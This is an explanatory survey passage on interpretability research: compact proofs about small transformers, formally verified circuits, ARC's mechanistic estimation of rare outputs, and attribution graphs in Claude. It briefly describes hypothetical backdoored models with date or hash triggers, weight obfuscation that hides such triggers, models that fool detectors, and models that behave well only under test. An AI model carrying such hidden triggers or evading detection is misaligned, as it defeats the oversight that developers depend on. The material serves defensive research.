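The second strategy relies on the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Gross and colleagues prove that a network can't fail on a varied sequence unless it also fails on a simpler one. To show that it gets 50, 12, 31, 7 right, it is enough to check sequences that have the same largest number, the same last number and only one other, such as 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 31, 31, 7. (The last number needs separate treatment because the network gives its answer at that position.)

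The third strategy uses the finding that attention favours larger numbers. A number far below the largest gets so little attention that it hardly matters which number it is, so the program uses a single worst case for all such numbers. In the network studied most closely, copying usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points. In the worst case, a number just below the largest could add about 13 points to a wrong answer, but a number four below could add only 0.3. The program counts a sequence as a failure when the next-largest number is too close to the largest. It counts about 7% of sequences as failures for this reason, even though the network gets nearly all of them right.

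Like interval bounds, this strategy can be loose when two quantities depend on the same number. Gross and colleagues tightened the bounds by moving the shared part from one quantity to the other before bounding them. Without this step, the proven accuracy falls from 70% to 35%.

### Does understanding help?

Trying every sequence requires no understanding and gives the best bound, so for four numbers the explanation only saves computing time. For longer sequences, the explanation makes a proof feasible. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, trying every sequence would take about a billion trillion times as much computation as training GPT-3. The second strategy proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

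The shorter proofs also leave less of the network unexplained. Trying every sequence means looking up about a billion scores, 64 for each sequence. The second strategy leaves about 16,000 numbers to look up, and the fourth about 4,000.

Across all the strategies, though, those that use more understanding tend to prove *less*, because a shorter description usually leaves something out and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever is missing. The effect of a good explanation appears when we compare different networks under the same strategy. Several strategies assume that a single pattern, the size of the number, accounts for nearly all of the attention scores. Networks that fit this assumption more closely tended to get higher bounds from proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in bounds between networks.

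### Small remainders that add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each matrix consists of one or two simple patterns and a small remainder that looks like random noise. Gross and colleagues could explain the patterns but not the remainders, so their proofs had to set an upper limit on the combined error the remainders could cause.

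In the network they studied most closely, moving from one number to the next raises the raw attention score by about 7. The table shows how much the four remainders could change the difference between two scores, according to four ways of calculating it:

| Method | Largest possible change |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders together and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply only some of them together | 5.7 |
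| Bound the effect of each one separately | 97 |
| Use only the overall size of each one | 2,732 |

The true value is harmless. The last figure is nearly 400 times the gap between neighbouring numbers, so a proof using it could not even rule out that the network ranks 0 above 63. The second and third methods account for the difference between 67.5% and 31.6% in the earlier table.

Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors. Without further information, a proof has to assume that each error pushes in the most harmful direction and that the next matrix magnifies it as much as possible. But errors that resemble noise mostly cancel. Multiplying out the matrices shows this, but a short proof is meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that the cancellation often has no short explanation. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of bounding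 the worst case, which researchers have since tried on random networks.

### A rate, with the failures unnamed

Accuracy is a rate, so a lower bound on it doesn't identify which sequences a network gets wrong. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million sequences, though the average network gives about 13,000.

To calculate the bound, the program proves that the network is right on every sequence in particular groups. Someone could therefore use the network only on those sequences, or recalculate the bound for a different input distribution. For the remaining sequences, the program doesn't establish whether the network's answer is right or wrong.

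Like most verifiers, these proofs treat the weights as exact numbers. Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding to later work.

### Three explanations of the same networks

Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Doing two rearrangements in a row always has the same effect as a single rearrangement. Researchers have trained small networks to take two rearrangements and identify that single equivalent.

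In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued that such a network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and picks the answer that matches the product. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and described a different method, closer to elimination. In their account, a unit might be inactive whenever the combined rearrangement moves the first card to third place, and otherwise favour the answers that don't make this move. Together, many such units would single out the right answer.

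In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the two mechanisms as inconsistent with each other and use the disagreement to argue that mechanistic interpretability needs agreed standards for judging explanations. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) had found that both explanations described real properties of individual units and that neither established how the units work together. Chughtai's team had not explained how ReLU units could multiply matrices. The explanation from Stander's team fitted many sets of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

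Stander's team tested their explanation by altering parts of a network and measuring how its accuracy changed. Wu and colleagues made the same alterations to a network they knew the explanation could not fit, and the results also seemed to support it. Such experiments can provide strong evidence against an explanation, but weaker evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues then offered a geometric explanation of their own. For five cards, the network mainly uses five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, one for each card. For four cards, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. Rearranging the cards rearranges the points in the same way, and each unit works with one pair of points. When the units cover all 25 pairs of points, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it differs from the right one. So if an ideal network of this kind is right about one pair of rearrangements,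 it is right about all 14,400 pairs.

Real networks are only close to this ideal. For each pair of rearrangements, the proof compares two quantities: the right answer's lead in the ideal network, and the most that this lead could shrink in the real one. If the lead is larger, the real network must also be right. Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on five cards:

| Proof | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
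|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Based on the elimination account | 0% | not reported |
| Based on the geometric account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average bound was 50.4%, but the proof gave nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The researchers examined the networks with poor bounds and found that many did not fit the explanation. Some, for example, lacked units for certain pairs of points. Among the 55 networks without such faults, the average bound was 91.7%. The researchers learned from the low bounds that they did not yet understand some of their networks, although all 100 fitted the earlier work's descriptions of single units.

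However, a bound of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because someone may have done a poor job of turning it into a proof. Wu and colleagues say that some worst-case assumptions in their proof for the elimination account may have been stricter than necessary. A high bound is more informative, because a short proof can hardly reach one unless the network comes close to the structure the proof assumes.

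The geometric account also solved a puzzle from the 2023 work by explaining why the networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs at least 25 units, and the rare kind needs at least 100.

### Circuits that provably match the network

A compact proof concerns a whole network's accuracy, but researchers more often want to know whether a small circuit accounts for a particular behaviour. The usual test is to switch off everything outside the circuit and check on some examples that the output stays about the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the examples with a proof. If $f_C$ is the circuit with the rest of the network set to zero, they require

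$$\|f_C(z)-f(z)\|\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z \text{ in } S$$

where *S* contains some chosen images and all slight changes to them. To check this, they place the network and the circuit side by side, feed both the same input, and have the verifier α,β-CROWN bound the difference between their outputs. Their search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It makes a removal permanent only if the verifier proves that the outputs still agree.

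They compared this with the same search using sampled images instead of proofs. The third column shows how often the circuits from the ordinary search really matched the network throughout *S*:

| Images | Components in circuit (ordinary / proven) | Ordinary circuits that match throughout *S* | Average time for proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 16 / 19 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
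| Handwritten digits | 13 / 16 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 29 / 30 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft | 6 / 7 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. Its circuits were nearly as large as the proven ones but usually failed to match the network on some slightly changed image. This is a serious problem for anyone drawing safety conclusions from circuits checked only on examples.

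Setting the other components to zero is also somewhat arbitrary, because they may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which these components could take any values they reach on slightly changed images. Between 33% and 63% of circuits from the ordinary methods passed, depending on the images and the method.

Even a proven circuit may contain more than it needs. Suppose three components carry the on/off values *a*, *b* and *b*, and the output is 1 when an odd number of them are on. The two copies of *b* cancel, so the output is *a*. Removing both copies changes nothing, but each looks essential because removing it alone can change the output. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, their search avoids this problem if it combines both kinds of test.

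A faithful circuit can still be unsafe. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a faithful circuit will usually make the same mistake. But the proof lets us apply conclusions about the circuit to the network. If the circuit's score for each label is within δ of the network's, and the circuit's top label leads every other by more than 2δ, the network must choose the same label.

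### From toy tasks to language models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) observes that compact proofs and proven circuits still work only on small models. It also describes Transformer Programs, an alternative to explaining a network after training. They restrict the network's design and training so that people can convert the finished network into an ordinary program.

One obstacle to larger models was that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a method that could automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations, in many layers at once, as combinations of items from a single list of features. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something people can understand. The proof treats this description as the explanation and limits how far it can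 be from the model's real activations. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit after layer *l*, then

$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\tau_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most that layer *l* can magnify a difference and $\tau_l$ is the new error in that layer. Suppose each layer could double a difference and added an error of only 0.01. After 20 layers, the limit would be above 10,000.

The researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within single layers of one type, but not for the whole model. The proof handles features one at a time, so much of the error arises where several features affect the same unit. They therefore trained crosscoders to let one feature dominate at each unit. When they kept only the strongest feature at every unit in one layer, the new crosscoder retained 63% of its usefulness, compared with 10% for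 an ordinary one. Proofs are easier to build on such features, but the bound for the whole model was still too loose to be useful.

In September 2026, Ladner and Althoff reported proofs about GPT-2 in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. GPT-2 is an OpenAI language model from 2019 whose smallest version has about 124 million weights. Researchers often study such models by training simpler networks to imitate individual layers, because people can label the imitations' features. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to calculate how far an imitation's output could be from the real layer's when someone rewords a sentence. The possible gap was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. Loose bounds don't fully explain the growth, because a direct search also found larger differences in later layers.

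Retraining one of the imitations with the verifier in mind reduced the proven gap by about 90%. But the verifier could prove for only two or three of a sentence's 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 after rewording. This may be partly because GPT-2 itself is unstable, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Ladner and Althoff add that even an accurate imitation may have too few features to represent something dangerous, which would then stay hidden.

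Each of their proofs covers one layer and applies only within a region built from the activations that sample rewordings produced. A proof for the whole model would also have to show that each layer's possible outputs stay inside the region assumed for the next layer. In the middle layer they examined most closely, the region was about five times too small for this. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many weights as this version of GPT-2, and 21 million times as many as the networks that find the largest of four numbers.

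## Random neural networks: estimating rare outputs without sampling

Many proofs about neural networks give loose bounds because they rely on worst-case assumptions. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to avoid these assumptions by aiming for a good estimate instead of a proof. It wants to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in testing.

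The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how developers could use such estimates. They would build a detector, *C*, that returns 1 if an output of the model *M* is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. A search would look for kinds of input that often lead to catastrophe, while training adjusted the model to make this rarer. Both steps require the chance of a catastrophe over an input distribution *D*:

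$$p=\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1]$$

Sampling can't measure this chance when it is very small. If *p* is one in 100 billion, even a billion random inputs will probably show no catastrophe. A capable model might also fool the detector, and a better estimate of *p* would not solve that problem.

### Estimating the chance of something nobody can trigger

Tiny probabilities matter because they can grow when circumstances change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it forged newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice an unlikely detail, such as the wrong president. With a good estimator, testers could instead describe a huge range of newspapers with names and events filled in at random, a tiny fraction of which would be convincing. The estimator might then reveal three units that each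 respond to one detail and together trigger the bad behaviour. The probability of that behaviour could be minute over the random newspapers but would be close to one in 2032.

Cryptographic hash functions provide a more extreme example. They scramble any input into a string of zeros and ones that is easy to calculate but very hard to trace back to the input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input begins with 60 zeros. With a good hash function, finding such an input would take about $2^{60}$ (roughly $10^{18}$) attempts. But someone who found this rule in the weights could immediately estimate the chance of triggering it as one in $2^{60}$.

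### Three conditions, each true one time in a million

ARC's own example is simpler. Suppose researchers find that the detector returns 1 only if three conditions are all true, and that each is true for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, then

$$p=10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}$$

Roughly estimating how often each condition is true takes about a million samples, so the whole estimate takes about three million. Sampling catastrophes directly would take about $10^{18}$ samples, or 32 years at a billion per second. Three million is only an order of magnitude, since a million samples have a 37% chance of containing no case of a one-in-a-million event. With 100 million samples for each condition, the typical error in the product of the three estimated frequencies would be about 17%.

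The error could be much larger if the conditions aren't independent. Suppose that when the first condition is true, the other two are also true one time in a thousand. The chance of catastrophe is then at least one in a billion, which is a billion times the estimate, but three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the dependence. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the mechanism.

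### Programs that failed together

Engineers once made a similar calculation about software when they proposed having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. They assumed that independent teams would make independent mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all ran on the same million random cases.

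Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But they failed together far more often than their individual failure rates would predict. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from those rates that two or more programs should have failed on the same case 127 times, and three or more less than once.

| Programs failing on the same case | Expected if independent | Observed |
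|---|---|---|
| Two or more | 127 | 1,255 |
| Three or more | about 0.5 | 704 |

One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 joint failures.

Knight and Leveson found that students who had never discussed the task made the same mistakes. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing whether the angle at one of them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

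In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They used models from several companies and three programming languages, but two or more programs still failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Letting three programs vote usefully reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, but independent failures would have reduced it to about 0.3.

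These experiments show the risk of multiplying small probabilities without a good reason to treat the failures as independent. They also support ARC's interest in mechanisms, because someone who read two of the students' programs and saw the same case missing from both would know not to multiply their failure probabilities.

### A best guess that can change

ARC's methods treat quantities as independent until given an explanation of how they are connected. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, a reasonable estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of the digits from 0 to 9, so the estimate for the sum of all twenty is 90. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate for the sum to 90.5. The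 estimate for each other digit stays at 4.5 until someone calculates that digit. The actual sum is 78, so the first estimate was reasonable but wrong, as estimates of this kind can always be.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture about how good such estimates can be. It concerns a network $M_\theta$ with weights θ, whose average output over random inputs someone wants to know. Running the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. In a simplified form, the principle states that for each type of network there is an estimator *G*, and for every choice of weights there is an explanation π, not much longer than the weights themselves, such that

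$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

and *G* takes no longer than sampling would, apart from a constant factor. *G* also has to be mechanistic.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, which represents a randomly chosen question. The same explanation has to work for all the questions, with errors no larger on average than those from sampling, and it is too short to list every answer.

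ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but usually explains it as a ban on assuming that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, and a first look at its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, unless there were an explanation for why the other outputs should also be 1. This counterintuitive estimate is a sensible precaution with a model that might behave well only when it detects a test.

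An explanation can make up for the lack of extrapolation. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 for 49% of inputs, but a first estimate suggests 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the explanation establishes that only ten of the bits affect the output, the estimator can find the exact average by checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

The principle is a bold conjecture. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) points out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to use.

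ARC had also made a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimates can always do slightly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after *N* runs is proportional to 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite. On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this holds for several kinds of problem but not in general. An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample. It does not refute the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

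### Explanations that people may not be able to read

Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can understand, even if they cover only part of a network. The Alignment Research Center instead wants complete explanations that an algorithm can use. It expects them to be as long as the network's list of weights and possibly just as incomprehensible to people.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis already shows that software can use reasoning that people struggle to read. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker checked the entire proof in 28 minutes. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's own attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

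ARC's explanations would give less assurance than proofs. A proof checker rejects a false step, but ARC doesn't require its estimator to verify the explanation it receives, so the accuracy of the estimate would depend on the process that produced the explanation.

### Passing averages through a network

Wu and colleagues tested this approach on untrained networks, whose weights are random. They tried to calculate each network's average output over random inputs from a bell curve without running the network.

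The toy network from the first section, max(0, *x* − *y*) + max(0, *y* − *x*), shows how this works. Suppose *x* and *y* are independent and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then *x* − *y* also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2. The average of max(0, *x* − *y*) is that standard deviation divided by √(2π), or about 0.564. The other unit has the same average, so the network's average output is about 1.128. Estimating this average to within about 0.001 by sampling would take about 727,000 runs of the network.

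The averages alone are not always enough. If the two units were independent, the variance of their sum would be about 1.36, but it is actually about 0.73 because one unit is always off when the other is on. A method that passes information through several layers therefore has to track how units vary together.

Cumulants are numbers that summarise this information. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones measure how much each unit varies and how pairs of units vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve and describe departures from it, such as lopsidedness. The algorithm starts with the inputs' cumulants and calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. An exact formula gives the effect of multiplying by the weights, but the ReLU step requires an approximation because setting negative totals to zero produces a distribution that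 isn't a bell curve.

The approximation works best in wide networks, which have many units in each layer. Each unit adds up many randomly weighted outputs, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. Tracking cumulants up to order *K* in a network of width *n* leaves a squared error proportional to $1/n^K$. When *K* = 3, doubling the width divides the squared error by eight.

Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their best algorithm takes time of order

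$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{compared with}\quad\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}\text{ for sampling}$$

so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial to its total, which a ReLU unit does not do, so they tested ReLU networks by experiment.

At width 256 with two hidden layers, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers it was usually 10 to 100 times smaller, and in some cases more than 100. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$ for *L* hidden layers of width *n*, so deeper networks would need to be wider.

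These figures count arithmetic operations, not running time. A small share of the operations takes up most of the current code's running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this. In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu invited the public to improve on ARC's algorithms, offering at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026). The contest began with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers, the depth at which the algorithms had started to do worse than sampling.

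### How well it works on rare events

To test rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if a unit's total is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the total exceeds 3. The networks had four hidden layers of width 256, including the layer with this function. The algorithm used about as much arithmetic as running the network 5,695 times.

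With only 5,695 runs, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. If an event has probability *p*, guessing zero gives an error of *p*, while the typical error from *N* samples is about $\sqrt{p/N}$, which is larger than *p* whenever *p* is below 1/*N*. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was less than 30% of the true probability. It was more accurate than sampling and three other methods for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

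This result is the best evidence so far that an event's rate can be estimated from the weights even when the event is too rare for testers to see. The theorem limits only the average squared error over many random networks, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular network. That estimate could be much too low, and the calculation might not show this. The estimate also doesn't identify the inputs that cause the event.

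Earlier experiments on trained language models were less successful. Hilton describes tests on small transformers with one to four layers, where the rare event was the model's top choice for the next token being a particular word. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. ARC's best method for using the model's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which favors inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias.

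If mechanistic estimates worked on trained models, developers could use them during training. Ordinary training may never include an example of a very rare disaster, in which case the model can't learn from it to avoid the disaster. Training that used an estimate of the disaster's probability could teach the model to avoid it. As a first step, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without using samples. The smaller network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

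### An average without the individual values

ARC uses a problem about whole numbers to show how an average can be predictable when the individual values are not. The Liouville function λ is +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for one with an odd count. For example, 10 is 2 × 5, so λ(10) is +1, while 12 is 2 × 2 × 3, so λ(12) is −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion.

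The values λ(1) to λ(20) add up to −4. Assuming the remaining values are similar gives an estimated average of −0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that one value gives no information about another, so the 20 checked values only change its estimate from 0 to $-4/2^{30}$, or about −0.000000004. This is far closer to the truth, but it doesn't help find any particular value, such as λ(12), which still requires factoring 12.

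The estimate assumes that +1 and −1 are equally common in the long run and that the values are uncorrelated. Mathematicians proved the first assumption long ago. In June 2026, ARC described the second as unproven and wrote that it "would follow from the Riemann Hypothesis". Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis came in November. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two of them have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

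The hypothesis provides a limit on the running total. For every δ above 0 there is a constant *A* such that

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda(i)\right|\le A\,N^{1/2+\delta}\quad\text{for every }N$$

So the average shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt N$, about the rate for fair coin tosses. At $N = 2^{30}$, $1/\sqrt N$ is about 0.00003, but the hypothesis gives no exact limit there because it doesn't specify *A*.

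But a small total doesn't establish that the values are uncorrelated. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, ... has a total that never exceeds 1, yet each value determines the next. Sarvadaman Chowla proposed a separate conjecture that nearby values of λ are uncorrelated. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore supports ARC's estimate of the average but not its stronger claim about the individual values.

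ARC accepts that a presumption of independence may be false. Its answer is the no-coincidence principle, which says that when a reasonable estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that someone could add to the explanation. The principle is also a conjecture, and even if such a reason exists, people might not be able to find it.

### Real inputs

The messages people send to a chatbot don't follow a known formula, as a bell curve does, and nobody can deduce from a network's weights how many users will ask about homework and how many about relationships. ARC is willing to learn this mix from samples because training has shaped the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped ordinary data that way. Researchers would fit a formula to the sampled messages and then calculate mechanistically what the model does with such inputs.

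In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve whose average is unknown. One can use *T* samples to estimate that average and then calculate the network's response, or run the network on every sample. Both methods have a squared error proportional to 1/*T*, but the first method's error is smaller by a constant factor. Language is far more complicated, and ARC has spent very little time on the problem. To cover attackers as well, the search for dangerous kinds of input would have to include the kinds attackers use.

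### The structure of trained networks

Training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack, and an explanation would have to describe that structure. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the work to a proof by induction, which starts with a simple case and then shows how to get from each case to the next. Random networks are part of the starting case. The next step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which Hilton expects to be much harder. Wu and colleagues suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but leave the details to later work.

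Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain completely. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next largest on which ARC has spent substantial effort has 432 weights, and ARC does not yet fully understand it.

It isn't clear what form an explanation should take. The rules of a game, a learning procedure and a random seed are in principle a complete description of AlphaZero, but using that description would mean training AlphaZero again. ARC is considering a series of programs that produce the same network, each longer than the last but faster to run. It says it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find good ones would be "a huge red flag". ARC's new executive director calls the research agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

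### Scrambled weights

The third obstacle is the thorough scrambling mentioned in the section on prime numbers, which cryptographers call indistinguishability obfuscation. It would remain even if researchers became very good at finding structure. If someone scrambled the model that misbehaves when the hash of its input begins with 60 zeros, no practical inspection of the weights would reveal the check, and testers would have almost no chance of triggering it. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble weights so thoroughly, but a hostile developer might.

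The Alignment Research Center's plan to watch training would require a second program running alongside it. This program would add to the explanation whenever the weights acquired new structure, so it could record the check before anything hid it. The center conjectures that the program would need no more computation than training itself, so the total would at most about double. A company could do this for a model it trains itself, but someone who downloads a finished weight file has no record of how the weights developed.

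## Language models: what looking inside has shown

Even a network with a few hundred weights can be hard to explain fully, and a language model has billions, so researchers settle for partial explanations. The most detailed method so far traces the computation behind a single answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin". It would give the same output whether it took two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or had memorised a similar sentence.

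The activity of single units doesn't settle the question, because most units respond to many unrelated concepts. A network can store more concepts than it has units if few of them are active at once. For example, two units can store three concepts if each concept is a direction 120° from the other two:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

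To test for A, we multiply the two activations by A's coordinates and add the results. This gives 1 if only A is present and −½ if only B or only C is, and a ReLU turns the −½ into zero. The test is correct whenever a single concept is present, even though the first unit is active for all three concepts and so we can't label that unit "A". If A and B are present together, the tests for A and B each give only ½, so the scheme needs most concepts to be absent most of the time.

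*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate such mixtures. The researchers train a second network to imitate the layers that process each token separately, much as others have done with GPT-2. The second network has far more units, called features, than the original, but its training penalises activity, so only about a hundred features are active at each token. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, and many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

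They then put the second network in place of the original layers and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. A contribution is the feature's activation times a weight. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 2. These contributions make up an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of features may still remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand.

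In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. These combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The graph also shows a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses both a two-step route and a shortcut.

These findings describe the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Next they gave the model the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" in the Dallas sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step is real and affects the answer, but only for this sentence. The model might handle a differently worded question in another way.

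### A satisfying account for one prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, by their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. They add that their published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason is that the substitute network is a rough copy. For a small test model with 18 layers, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out tokens the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence. When researchers study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the numbers match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. Even when a substitute matches the original's output, it may reach that output by different steps.

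The method also treats attention as fixed, so it traces what information moves from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the small model correctly continues with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention, which the graph leaves out.

Lindsey and colleagues are optimistic about using such methods to check models for deception, but warn against exaggerating how ready the methods are. If a search found no problem, they would count this as only "a very modest update" against the model being dangerous, because they could easily have missed one.

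### Descriptions in plain English

A newer tool needs no graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair. The first receives the activations at one token, a long list of numbers, and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second sees only this text and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

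$$1-\frac{\text{average of }\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{average of }\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where *h* is the real list, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average list. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. To get readable text, the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the passage leading up to each token. This brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

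The tool can suggest explanations that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. One message that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, which might have been the cause, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. This is a good use of the tool because the researchers could check the faulty examples without trusting the descriptions.

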